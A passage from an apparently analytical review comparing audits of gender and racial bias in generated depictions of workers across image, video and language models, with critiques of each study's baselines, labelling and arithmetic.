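Gen-4's result affects how to interpret other audits. *BAFIS* (2026), a benchmark that uses English and German prompts, reports an almost equal split between men and women for FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3, and more gender bias with English prompts than with German ones. If the list of jobs is balanced, a faithful model would produce an equal split overall, but so would one that drew every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man. *BAFIS* compares its pictures with German employment statistics, but those don't correspond directly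 to its 151 occupations.

### Men by default

DALL-E 3's results were very different in a Finnish audit. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) sorted occupations into five bands by the share of women among Finnish workers. In March and April 2024 they made four pictures of each job with DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT, and four with Ideogram, which was free to use. They discarded pictures without a visible face, which left 602.

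| Women among Finnish workers | Women drawn by Ideogram | Women drawn by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

DALL-E 3's column is one of the clearest published examples of a shift towards men. Nearly all its pictures of gender-balanced occupations showed men, as did more than half its pictures of occupations in which over 90% of workers are women. Overall, 87% of the people it drew were men. OpenAI reported 86% for a different set of prompts in 2025.

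One possible explanation for the conflict with *BAFIS* is that the two audits used different versions of the step in which ChatGPT rewrites prompts. Leppälampi and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gap between their two generators. Ideogram returned four pictures at a time, with some variety among them, while they had to prompt DALL-E 3 repeatedly to get four.

Ideogram's figures all fall within the real bands, and Leppälampi and colleagues conclude that the model reflected the actual distribution. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the middle bands are 20 or 30 points wide and four pictures give very little information about any one job. A model could also match the average for balanced occupations by drawing half of them with only women and the other half with only men. The audit does establish that a shift as large as DALL-E 3's was avoidable with the technology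 of early 2024.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown also found that men made up 76.4% of the people drawn, and 57.6% even in the ten jobs they class as historically female. They call this reversed stereotyping and treat it as their most striking result.

A male majority among nurses and florists would not be a stronger version of the usual stereotype, since the stereotype says that nurses and florists are women. Averaging the official figures for each group of ten jobs shows what is going on:

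| | Women among US workers | Women drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Ten historically male jobs | 20% | 5% |
| Ten historically female jobs | 81% | 42% |

The gap in percentage points is much larger in the second row, but the odds of drawing a man are too high by a similar factor in both, about five in the first and a little under six in the second. The numbers therefore fit a uniform shift towards men, with hardly any exaggeration of the contrast between the rows.

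Gupta and Brown rank the four versions partly by a "stereotype score", which is the distance between the share of men and 50%. When a model has a male default, adding men to the pictures of librarians or social workers moves those jobs closer to 50% at first, so the score improves while the pictures get further from the workforce. The two measures rank the versions differently:

| Version | Men drawn, all jobs | Average gap in the share of women | Average distance from an even split |
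|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | 29.1 points |

The title *Newer Is Not Fairer* is defensible because SDXL did worse than its predecessors. But version 3 Medium, the newest of the four versions tested, was the most accurate when compared with the actual workforce. It did no better than version 1.5 on the stereotype score, but that score doesn't use a real-world baseline. Version 3 Medium dates from 2024, and Gupta and Brown left out version 3.5 because their hardware couldn't run it, so their 2026 paper provides little evidence about whether current models are fairer.

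SDXL's poor result may be partly due to image size. Gupta and Brown ran all four versions at 512 × 512 pixels. The first two were made for that size, but Stability AI, the developer, designed SDXL for pictures of about 1024 × 1024. Running a model far below its intended size can crop or distort the people in its pictures, and a face classifier may then misread them. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because version 3 Medium was also designed for larger pictures and had the best result. Running SDXL again at 1024 × 1024 with the same prompts would test whether size contributed.

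The figures for nurses are a bigger worry. DeepFace, the program that labelled the pictures, marked 35% to 42% of the nurses as men, depending on the version. Other audits of closely related models found far fewer. In *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025), nine people labelled pictures from SDXL 1.1, and nearly all the nurses were women. Naik and Nushi found almost no male nurses in the first Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues tested five models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and found an average of 96% women in nursing jobs. That average would be impossible if one of the five had drawn 42% men.

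Wording could account for some of the difference, since Gupta and Brown found that results for historically female jobs were especially sensitive to it. DeepFace is a more likely cause. It labelled pictures even when it detected no face, and two of the five prompts specified a scene at work, in which faces may be small. DeepFace doesn't generally mislabel women as men, though. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used it on 1024-pixel pictures with clear faces, and it labelled 94% of the people from one model as women.

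If DeepFace missed four in ten women across all the Stable Diffusion pictures, roughly the rate suggested by the pictures of nurses, then women would make up about 70% of the people shown in historically female jobs, rather than a minority. Women would still be under-represented in both groups of jobs.

An error this large would have produced about eight wrong labels in the paper's check of 50 pictures, but the check found only two, which is evidence against it. However, a random sample of 50 pictures from 20 jobs contains only two or three nurses, too few to test the labels for that job. The finding that the pictures shift towards men is therefore fairly well supported, but better labels are needed to test the claim that men are the majority in women's jobs.

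The paper also contains numerical errors. It reports that women are 82% of social workers and 22% of those drawn by version 2.1, but gives the gap as −62 points instead of −60. It puts the share of men among social workers at 71% to 80% in the three older versions, but the gaps listed for those versions imply 78% to 80%. It also lists six jobs as having a clear male majority in all four versions, but by its own figures only cleaners did. The share of men among florists and hair stylists was within the margin of error of 50% in at least one version, and only 33% of librarians were men in another.

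A side test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 has a similar problem. Gupta and Brown made 20 pictures for each of five jobs and report that 68.5% of the people were men, which isn't possible with 100 pictures. The figures for the five jobs average 70%. The comparable figure for Stable Diffusion was 84.5%, so the OpenAI model probably drew more women in these jobs. None of these errors changes the direction of a result, but they are a reason not to rely on the paper's figure for any single occupation.

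### Race

Fewer audits compare the race of generated workers with labour statistics. Sufian and colleagues have some of the best labels, but they did not compare their results with those statistics. They made 100 pictures of each of ten jobs with five downloadable models, and nine people of different backgrounds independently labelled every picture. They used the majority label and excluded pictures without one.

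The models differed so much that a single verdict on the five would be misleading:

- Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest range. White people were 60% to 85% of the workers, and 27% of the lawyers were Black.
- SDXL 1.1 drew 76% to 95% white people, depending on the job.
- FLUX.1-dev drew some variety among nurses and caregivers, but every one of its chief executives was white.
- Kandinsky 3.0 drew mostly white people in most jobs, while 75% of its caregivers were Black.
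- Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, drew 95% to 99% East Asian people in every job except politician, where 98% were white.

The two patterns seen with gender also appear here. Qwen-Image's images shift almost uniformly towards one group, while Kandinsky's show a strong contrast between caregivers and everyone else. Sufian and colleagues conclude that white men dominate high-status jobs in all five models, but that can't be right for Qwen-Image's chief executives and lawyers.

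They also say that the models "amplify" social imbalances, but they didn't test this. Some of their gender results do suggest it when compared with US figures. In every model, all or nearly all the nurses were women, compared with 87% of real registered nurses. Women were 3% of the chief executives drawn by FLUX.1-dev and none of those drawn by Kandinsky and Qwen-Image, compared with about 31% of real chief executives. We would expect errors in these opposite directions if the models exaggerate gender differences between jobs, but two jobs and one prompt wording are limited evidence.

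A model that scores well on racial diversity can still differ from the actual workforce. Sufian and colleagues rank Stable Diffusion 3.5 first for racial diversity. But all lawyers of colour together make up about 23% of American lawyers, according to American Bar Association figures quoted by LawNext, a legal technology site. By that standard, a model that draws 27% of its lawyers as Black over-represents Black lawyers.

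Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) found the same tension in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, which compares Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell with a proper baseline, US Census data. They generated 100 pictures for each of 150 prompts, which cover 50 occupations, 50 surnames and 50 places. They sampled the occupations in which each racial group is best represented, whereas most audits choose jobs for their gender stereotypes. Their list therefore includes jobs where a default to white people should be easy to see.

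Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two models. Stable Diffusion produced the widest range of skin tones but differed most from the census overall, so a model can draw a wide variety of people and still match them badly to the prompts. In these overall rankings, surnames and places count as much as jobs. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the images. Mucher and colleagues present the experiments mainly as a trial of their method.

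Gupta and Brown also report race but don't compare it with the workforce. The share of white people in the images rose from 57% to 62% over the four versions of Stable Diffusion. White people were slightly less common in the historically male jobs than in the historically female ones, mainly because DeepFace labelled more of the engineers, programmers and scientists as Asian.

All of this assumes that the US is the right country for comparison, and *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) gives that assumption some support. In five downloadable models, pictures from prompts that named no country looked most like those from prompts that named the United States. But that test covered buildings, food and clothing as well as people, and Qwen-Image was one of the five models. A generator can apparently default to American-looking scenes in one test and to East Asian workers in another, so American racial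 statistics are a doubtful basis for judging it.

### Video

The most widely reported audit of video generators is Kapwing's *AI Diversity Report*. Kapwing has a stake in the market, since its video platform offers customers AI models from other developers. Its researchers tested Google's Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2, Kling and Hailuo Minimax, with data from October 2025. LawNext reported the results in January 2026.

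The researchers asked video generators for up to 25 workers in the same job per video, such as 25 chief executives, and counted the people by eye. They compared the share of women with US figures from several sources. In the videos, men made up 89% of the chief executives. Women made up 22% of the lawyers, compared with 41% in the US figures, and Hailuo Minimax generated no female lawyers.

Kapwing emphasises that women were under-represented in high-paid jobs, by an average of 8.7 percentage points. But they were also under-represented in low-paid jobs, by an average of 7.0 points, and in every job tested except dishwasher, cashier and politician. This looks more like a general shift towards men than a bias specific to well-paid work.

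Individual results were much more erratic than the averages. Sora 2 over-represented women among dishwashers by 53 percentage points, and Hailuo Minimax under-represented them among teachers by 61. Chance may explain some of this, because 25 people in one video are not 25 independent draws. If a model makes the first few teachers male, the rest of the group will probably look similar. The number of videos therefore matters more than the number of people, but Kapwing doesn't report how many videos it used.

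White people made up 77% of the workers the models drew in high-paid jobs and 54% in low-paid jobs. The real American workforce is also divided by race and pay, but Kapwing compares the models' racial mix only with that of the US population as a whole, so its figures can't show whether the models widened the real difference or copied it. The report is also inconsistent about Asian workers. Its summary says the models drew them three times as often in low-paid jobs as in high-paid ones, while its main text gives an increase of 60%.

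LawNext provides the missing real-world figures for two legal jobs. Black, Latino and Asian people were 18% of the lawyers in the videos, a little below the real 23% share for lawyers of colour. They were 49% of the judges, about twice the estimated real share, but women were under-represented among the judges by about nine percentage points.

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) scores how strongly Sora's videos of a job are associated with a gender or a race, rather than counting the people in them. For 17 occupations, the associations reflected the real make-up of the workforce. This agreement shows that the model puts jobs in roughly the right order, but it doesn't rule out exaggeration. If a model halved the number of women in every job, the order would stay the same. In the audit by Contreras, for example, the share of men drawn in each job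 correlated strongly with the real share (r = 0.87), even though the systems drew too many men overall.

### The generators of late 2026

Researchers have studied this question much less in the image models that most people now use. The largest test of these models is *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), which covers 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 and Midjourney v8. It includes eight occupations, from doctor to retail worker. But it studies attractiveness, and its main prompts specify the worker's sex and ethnicity or nationality, so those pictures can't show whom a model draws by default. Some of its 51,300 pictures came from prompts that left out one of these details, and researchers could compare those with labour statistics.

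In January 2026, Balestrio tested what kind of person two fairly recent commercial models depict by default, using prompts that didn't mention jobs. Each model generated 400 pictures for "a person" and 400 for each of three near-synonyms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed women in 93.7% of its pictures, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed men in 70.6%. About 96% of each model's pictures showed white people.

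How often the OpenAI model drew men depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Men were 99% of its pictures for "a human being" and 28% for "someone". Google's model drew mostly women for all four wordings.

If these defaults carry over to occupations, the output of Google's model would shift uniformly towards women, the reverse of what most audits of older models found. They may not carry over, because a job title gives a model much more information than "a person" does. Even Gen-4, which did not favour men overall, drew them in 96% of its pictures of male-stereotyped jobs. The table below therefore mostly describes models released by the end of 2025.

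| Study | Models | Baseline | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and Nushi | DALL-E 2, first Stable Diffusion | US workforce | Large errors in both directions |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Two Flux and three Stable Diffusion models | US workforce | Shift towards men combined with exaggerated contrast, which is stronger in Flux |
| Contreras | 13 commercial systems | US and world workforces | Mainly a shift towards men on average; exaggerated contrast in Gen-4; flattened differences in Nova Canvas |
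| Leppälampi and colleagues | Ideogram 1.0, DALL-E 3 | Finnish workforce | Ideogram: neither, as far as group averages can show; DALL-E 3: very large shift towards men |
| Gupta and Brown | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium | US workforce | Shift towards men, of uncertain size |
| Sufian and colleagues | Five downloadable models | None | Gender: signs of exaggerated contrast beside US figures; race: differs by model |
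| Mucher and colleagues | Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Flux Schnell | US Census (race) | Too many white people, most of all in Imagen; shift and contrast not separated |
| Kapwing | Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling, Hailuo Minimax | US workforce (gender) | Shift towards men on average, with erratic results for single jobs |

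## Do language models exaggerate who does which job?

Most image generators draw too many men. Recent language models usually create too many female characters, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Many of these language models also exaggerate the gender differences between jobs. Older models behaved differently, and tests of them still influence how people describe the problem.

### The early tests

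In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) studied a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that was then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They had it finish sentences such as "The woman works as a" and collected 396,000 answers. Some prompts gave a religion, an ethnicity or a first name.

GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than it gave men. Eight job titles made up half of its answers for women, compared with 16 for men. The top five titles for women, led by waitress and nurse, made up 41% of the answers, while the five most common jobs among real American women account for only 17%.

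In the same data, GPT-2 slightly understated how much women's share of workers differs between jobs. It made that share too high by 8.7 percentage points on average in jobs where women are less than a quarter of US workers, and too low by 6.5 points in jobs where they are more than three quarters. This can be true even though GPT-2 made 11% of women nurses, when the real figure is about 4%. If it also gave men that job nearly three times too often, women's share of nurses would still be right.

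However, this test could not have detected a general preference for one gender, because Kirk and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts about men and women and then weighted the answers to match the real workforce. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) later had GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, write stories about workers without specifying a gender. Men were the main characters in 82% of the stories.

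By 2023, the usual test was a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, paired a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, and asked the model who the pronoun referred to. Each pair appeared in four versions, because a single answer could have an innocent explanation. A model might always pick the subject of the sentence, or might treat nurses as likelier than doctors to be late:

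| Sentence | Always picks the subject | Always picks the nurse | Follows the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late | Doctor | Nurse | Nurse |
| The nurse phoned the doctor because she was late | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| The doctor phoned the nurse because he was late | Doctor | Nurse | Doctor |
| The nurse phoned the doctor because he was late | Nurse | Nurse | Doctor |

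Only the last column changes with the pronoun. Kotek and colleagues wrote 15 such sets and ran each sentence three times on four models. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When the sentence made clear who the pronoun referred to, for example by naming the nurse John, they answered correctly at least 97% of the time, so they could follow the grammar.

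The models' explanations were unreliable. In one pair of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, a model picked the professor for "he" and the teaching assistant for "she", and gave the same explanation for both answers, that the pronoun refers to the closest noun.

Kotek and colleagues conclude that the models amplify stereotypes beyond US labour statistics, at least for women. This comparison is not straightforward, because the statistics give the share of women among doctors, while the test measures how often a model picks the doctor over the nurse. Women are about 46% of American doctors and 87% of registered nurses. If the doctor and the nurse are equally likely to be late, "she" should refer to the nurse about 1.9 times as often as to the doctor (87 ÷ 46), and "he" should refer to the doctor about 4.2 times as often as to the nurse (54 ÷ 13).

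A model with perfectly accurate associations would therefore follow the stereotype most of the time. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would follow the stereotype every time. The four models did give the same answer in all three runs for about 90% of the sentences. The test is good evidence that the models relied on gender stereotypes, but it can't show how much they exaggerated them.

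Later tests of this type have similar limits. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) had 22 models continue sentences about 80 jobs, and almost all the models favoured "she" for female-dominated jobs and "he" for male-dominated ones. This doesn't show that they exaggerate, because a model that matched the workforce exactly would also favour those pronouns.

### More women, in the same order

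Chen and colleagues used a prompt closer to everyday requests, asking for the opening of a story and the full name of its main character, who had a particular job. They ran it 75 times for each of 106 occupations on ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Google's Gemini, starting a new conversation each time. A program inferred the character's gender from the name, and its labels matched human labels for 98.8% of a 3,000-story sample.

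Women were the main characters in roughly 65% to 80% of the stories, depending on the model. Averaged over the occupations, each model's share of women was 14 to 29 percentage points higher than the share in the US workforce. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men did so in only five. Lawyers, for example, were usually women.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most female to most male. They compared each model's ranking with labour statistics and with a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female they thought each job was. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Every model's ranking was closer to the ratings (0.46 to 0.74) than to the labour statistics (0.34 to 0.66).

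The paper's subtitle calls this combination a paradox, but it's what a uniform shift looks like. The table below uses invented models. One multiplies the odds of a woman by four in every job. The other squares the odds first, which exaggerates the contrast between jobs, and then multiplies them by four:

| Women among real workers | Shift towards women | Shift plus exaggerated contrast |
|---|---|---|
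| 5% | 17% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% | 98% |

Both models greatly overrepresent women overall, yet both rank the jobs in the real order. As with Sora's videos, a model can rank jobs correctly and still exaggerate the differences between them. In the last column, the job with 20% women looks accurate only because the overall excess of women and the exaggerated differences cancel out.

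The finding that models follow stereotypes more closely than reality is also less secure than the finding about women's overall share. For GPT-4o, the two correlations were almost the same (0.57 and 0.54). Official statistics often group several of the rated jobs, such as "writer" and "author", into one category. This blurs the real ranking and may reduce a model's agreement with it.

A newer audit, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), found results similar to those in the last column of the table. The researchers had the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without telling it the workers' gender. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, women made up a larger share of workers in the narratives than in the 2025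 US workforce.

Post-training made women more common, but the differences between jobs remained very large. The odds of a secretary being a woman were about eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist. Gadhia and colleagues picked the 15 jobs partly using a preliminary test of the model, which could have inflated the shift, but the model also leaned towards women in nearly all of the 84 jobs they considered.

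*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) instead reports that the numbers of male and female characters differed by only about 2% across 25 occupations. With the paper's correction method, Claude produced exactly 12 men and 12 women in 21 of the 25. If the gender in each story were an independent coin toss, that split would happen in about four occupations. Claude was probably balancing the stories against each other within a batch, which it can't do when every request starts a new conversation.

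### One worker repeated thousands of times

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits, used profiles instead of stories. The researchers used a single prompt to request the name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography of a worker in the United States. They covered 41 occupations, chosen to resemble those in the 2015 image-search study by Kay and colleagues, and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. They generated 10,000 profiles per occupation with each model except DeepSeek, with which they generated 1,000, and compared the profiles with US figures for 2023. The paper reports more than 1.5 million profiles in total, although these counts give about 1.27 million.

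A language model produces a "modal worker" when it returns the most common type of worker in a job every time. If 60% of the people in a job are men and a model always returns a man, it gets the majority right but leaves out the women who do 40% of the work. In the typical occupation, all of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender, as did 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini.

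If a model always chose the real majority gender for every job, it would exaggerate the contrast between jobs as much as possible. It would depict only men in a job that is 45% women and only women in a job that is 55% women. This could happen even if the model had learned accurate associations, as long as it had a strong tendency to return the most likely answer.

The models didn't always choose the real majority, however. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the profiles had the gender that is in the minority among real workers. Twenty of these reversals put women in the majority in a male-dominated job:

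- Women are 23% of chefs, but they were 59% to 100% of the chefs in all four models.
- Women are 36% of chemists and 46% of doctors, but three of the four models made most of them women.
- Women are 15% of engineers and 20% of software developers, but Gemini made them 78% and 85%.

Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were even more likely to be men than in reality. Women were also over-represented among nurses, childcare workers and housekeepers, although their real share of these jobs is already so high that it has little room to increase.

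Van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve for each model to separate the shift from the exaggerated contrast. Their coefficients can be converted to the measures used earlier for images, where b = 1 means that a model reproduces the differences between jobs faithfully. The paper gives an ordinary regression and a "robust" one, which gives less weight to occupations that fit the curve badly:

| Model | Shift in women's share, ordinary / robust | Contrast (b), ordinary / robust |
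|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +11 / +11 points | 2.3 / 3.4 |
| Mistral-medium | +10 / +7 points | 2.2 / 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +10 / +9 points | 2.7 / 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +1 / −8 points | 1.1 / 1.6 |

Both columns describe the median occupation, where 36% of real workers are women. GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek shift towards women and also strongly exaggerate the contrast between jobs. The paper describes the exaggeration as small, but its summary measure seems to average the slope over the whole range of jobs. A curve that runs from 0% to 100% can't be much steeper than reality on average, even if it rises abruptly in the middle.

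Gemini is harder to classify because its shift changes sign between the two methods. This probably happens because the robust method discounts the engineers and software developers whom Gemini made mostly women. The paper also reports that women are under-represented by 6.1 points across all four models together. That figure contradicts three of the four individual results and the paper's statement that women are modestly over-represented, so it's best ignored.

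In the profiles, three of the models also typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries, while the median real gap was $7,592 a year in men's favour.

### Race in generated profiles

On average, the generated profiles under-represented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Part of the White shortfall arises because official statistics can count one worker as both White and Hispanic, while fewer than 1% of the generated profiles had more than one label. If a model copied the real workforce of maids and housekeeping cleaners exactly but labelled every Hispanic worker only as Hispanic, its White share could be as low as 25% instead of about 75%.

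The four average gaps add up to −11 instead of zero, which suggests that double counting explains roughly a third of the missing White workers. It doesn't explain the extra Hispanic workers. Nearly all of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic, and the four models together overstated the Hispanic share in that job by about 48 points.

GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek clearly exaggerated how much the share of Asian workers differs between occupations. They slightly under-represented Asian workers in the median occupation, but over-represented them overall because of large excesses in particular jobs. Mistral's Asian share of biologists, for example, was 87 percentage points too high. Some of these jobs don't fit any familiar stereotype, such as librarian, where DeepSeek overstated the Asian share by 82 points.

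The models included almost no Black workers in most occupations and placed them mainly in a few, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output. A shortfall of nine percentage points is much more serious for Black workers than it would be for White workers, because their real share of most jobs is already small.

Gemini produced about as much racial variety within each job as the real workforce has, but it also had the largest shortfall of White workers. Mucher and colleagues found a similar combination in images.

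All of these results come from one prompt, so the four models' agreement could partly be due to the word "profile" or the form they had to fill in. The providers have since retired some of the model versions.

### Dialect and job prestige

A model can also infer race from the way someone writes, and match the person to a job accordingly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), using pairs of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each tweet into a prompt about its writer, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to various occupations.

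Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The jobs most strongly linked to African American English included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, while psychologist, professor and economist were among the most weakly linked. The prestige scores came from a 2012 dataset of more than 80 occupations, according to Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*.

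The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that across 65 jobs, the strength of a job's link with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. The relationship held in every model but was weaker in GPT-3.5, which mostly associated the dialect with music and entertainment.

This isn't amplification in the sense used for gender, because there are no labour statistics for speakers of a dialect to compare with. In the study, the wording of a tweet was enough to lower the prestige of the jobs a model suggested. A general bias against non-standard English doesn't explain the result well, since Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and text with random errors. When they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the adjectives the models gave were all positive, so asking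 directly would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers have retested the dialect bias on newer models, but mostly without the prestige scores. *Aligning to What?* (2025) repeated the experiment with those scores, focusing on post-training. In the broadest test of recent models, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, matching texts in the two dialects. All 19 rated the writers of the African American English versions as less hireable, and the share of "yes" answers fell by 31 percentage points on average.

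They also rated the texts as much less professional in tone, which some people would call an accurate judgement of how employers see informal writing. The lower hireability scores are harder to defend that way, because the content was identical. The test used only 15 pairs of self-introductions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

When the only clue was a name, the result reversed, and all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. An employer who checked a hiring tool only by swapping names could conclude that it favoured minority applicants, even if it marked down anyone who wrote in dialect.

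Two other studies also find that dialect bias persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model rates two versions of a text together, as a recruiter comparing applicants might ask it to. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) finds the bias in ten models from several regions of the world. Neither study measures job prestige, so the evidence that models steer dialect speakers towards less prestigious work still comes mainly from GPT-4 and its predecessors.

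### Why text and images disagree

Text and image models can differ even under one product name. In the stories Chen and colleagues collected, GPT-4o over-represented women by about 19 percentage points compared with the US workforce. In OpenAI's own test of GPT-4o's image generator, 79% of the people in single-person pictures were men. The prompts differed, and some of OpenAI's didn't mention a job, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the prompts alone.

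About half of scientists are women in the official category that both audits used. Gupta and Brown found that women made up only 1% to 18% of the scientists generated by four versions of Stable Diffusion, while in OLMo 3's narratives their share was higher than in the real workforce. Text and images mostly agree on the occupations most dominated by one gender. Construction workers are men in both, and nurses are usually women. Text and images disagree most on mixed occupations and on professions such as engineering, where some language models have reversed the real majority and image models have exaggerated it.

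Image generators and language models also differ on race. Most image generators draw too many White people, while the four language models in the profile audit produced too few, even allowing for double counting.

Some image models are exceptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, defaults to women much as the language models do. Part of the contrast may also arise because several of the image models in these audits are older than the language models. No study has tested current versions of both on the same jobs.

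When a chatbot rewrites a request before passing it to an image model, a language model that favours women could offset an image model that favours men. In the Finnish audit, however, DALL-E 3 still drew mostly men.

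## How do images mark status, and how are office, sales and finance workers shown?

A picture of a worker suggests the job's status as well as who does it. Viewers can judge that status from the worker's age, skin tone, expression, pose and clothes, and from the room. Suppose an image generator showed equal numbers of men and women as bank employees, but gave the men grey hair and large offices and the women headsets and wide smiles. Counting the men and women would not reveal this difference in status.

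Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, distinguish representational bias (how often a group appears) from presentational bias (how its members look when they appear). Presentational bias is harder to compare with reality because official statistics cover workers' ages and pay but not their smiles or head tilt. Researchers therefore often have to compare one group of pictures with another.

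### Skin tone and family income

Colourism is the unequal treatment of people according to how dark their skin is, including among people of the same race. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, looked for it in three commercial image models. They chose 210 occupations from an international list and asked each model for portraits of a worker in each occupation, both "from a high income family" and "from a low income family". Each request had a basic version and a stricter one, which also specified no makeup, a neutral expression and a plain background. This produced 2,520 portraits, of which 2,515 were usable.

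They scored each face on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). All three models drew lighter faces for the high-income prompts:

| Model | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image-mini | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.9 | 4.4 | 1.57 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.3 | 5.1 | 0.70 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Researchers usually call a value of 0.8 large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random low-income portrait would be darker than a random high-income one about 90% of the time for GPT-5 Image-mini and about 69% of the time for Grok 2 Image.

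Most faces were fairly light whatever the prompt. Across the three models, 96% of the high-income portraits and 69% of the low-income portraits fell in the lighter half of the scale. The stricter prompts seemed to narrow this gap a little, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The paired prompts used by Maurya and colleagues differ only in their income wording. Every occupation appears equally often with "high" and "low", so differences between occupations cancel out, and the gap in the table is an average of the gaps within each job. If the study had compared portraits of surgeons with those of drivers, any difference in skin tone might have come from the jobs, the countries where people do them, or the clothes they wear.

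However, the design isolates the effect of a worker's family background, not the standing of the job, because it compares people in the same job, such as accountants from poor and rich families. The main results pool all 210 occupations, so they don't show whether the models draw bank managers with lighter skin than cashiers. Every prompt also included an income level, so it is unclear whether "high income" lightened the faces, "low income" darkened them, or both.

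Maurya and colleagues conclude that the models "encode and amplify" stereotypes. Their results support "encode", but they couldn't test amplification because they had no figures on the real skin tones of richer and poorer workers in these jobs. The income words may also have changed which country a model depicted. Some job titles were local, such as "boda boda driver", an East African motorcycle-taxi driver.

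The scores came from another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In a test on photographs of real people, it was off by 0.93 points on average and put 81% of the pictures in the right broad category (light, fair or dark). Sixty human volunteers averaged 59%. But the test set contained only 19 different people and no generated faces.

The average error of 0.93 points is larger than Grok's income gap of 0.79, but random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of portraits. Errors that depend on the income wording could still create a false gap. For instance, if the low-income portraits had dimmer lighting or shabbier clothes, GPT-5 mini might score the same skin as darker.

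The scoring request contained only the portrait, a picture of the scale and standard instructions, so GPT-5 mini couldn't use the income words directly. An error of this kind is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.6 points, but it could explain part of Grok's gap. Having people score a sample of the portraits, cropped to the face, would help test this.

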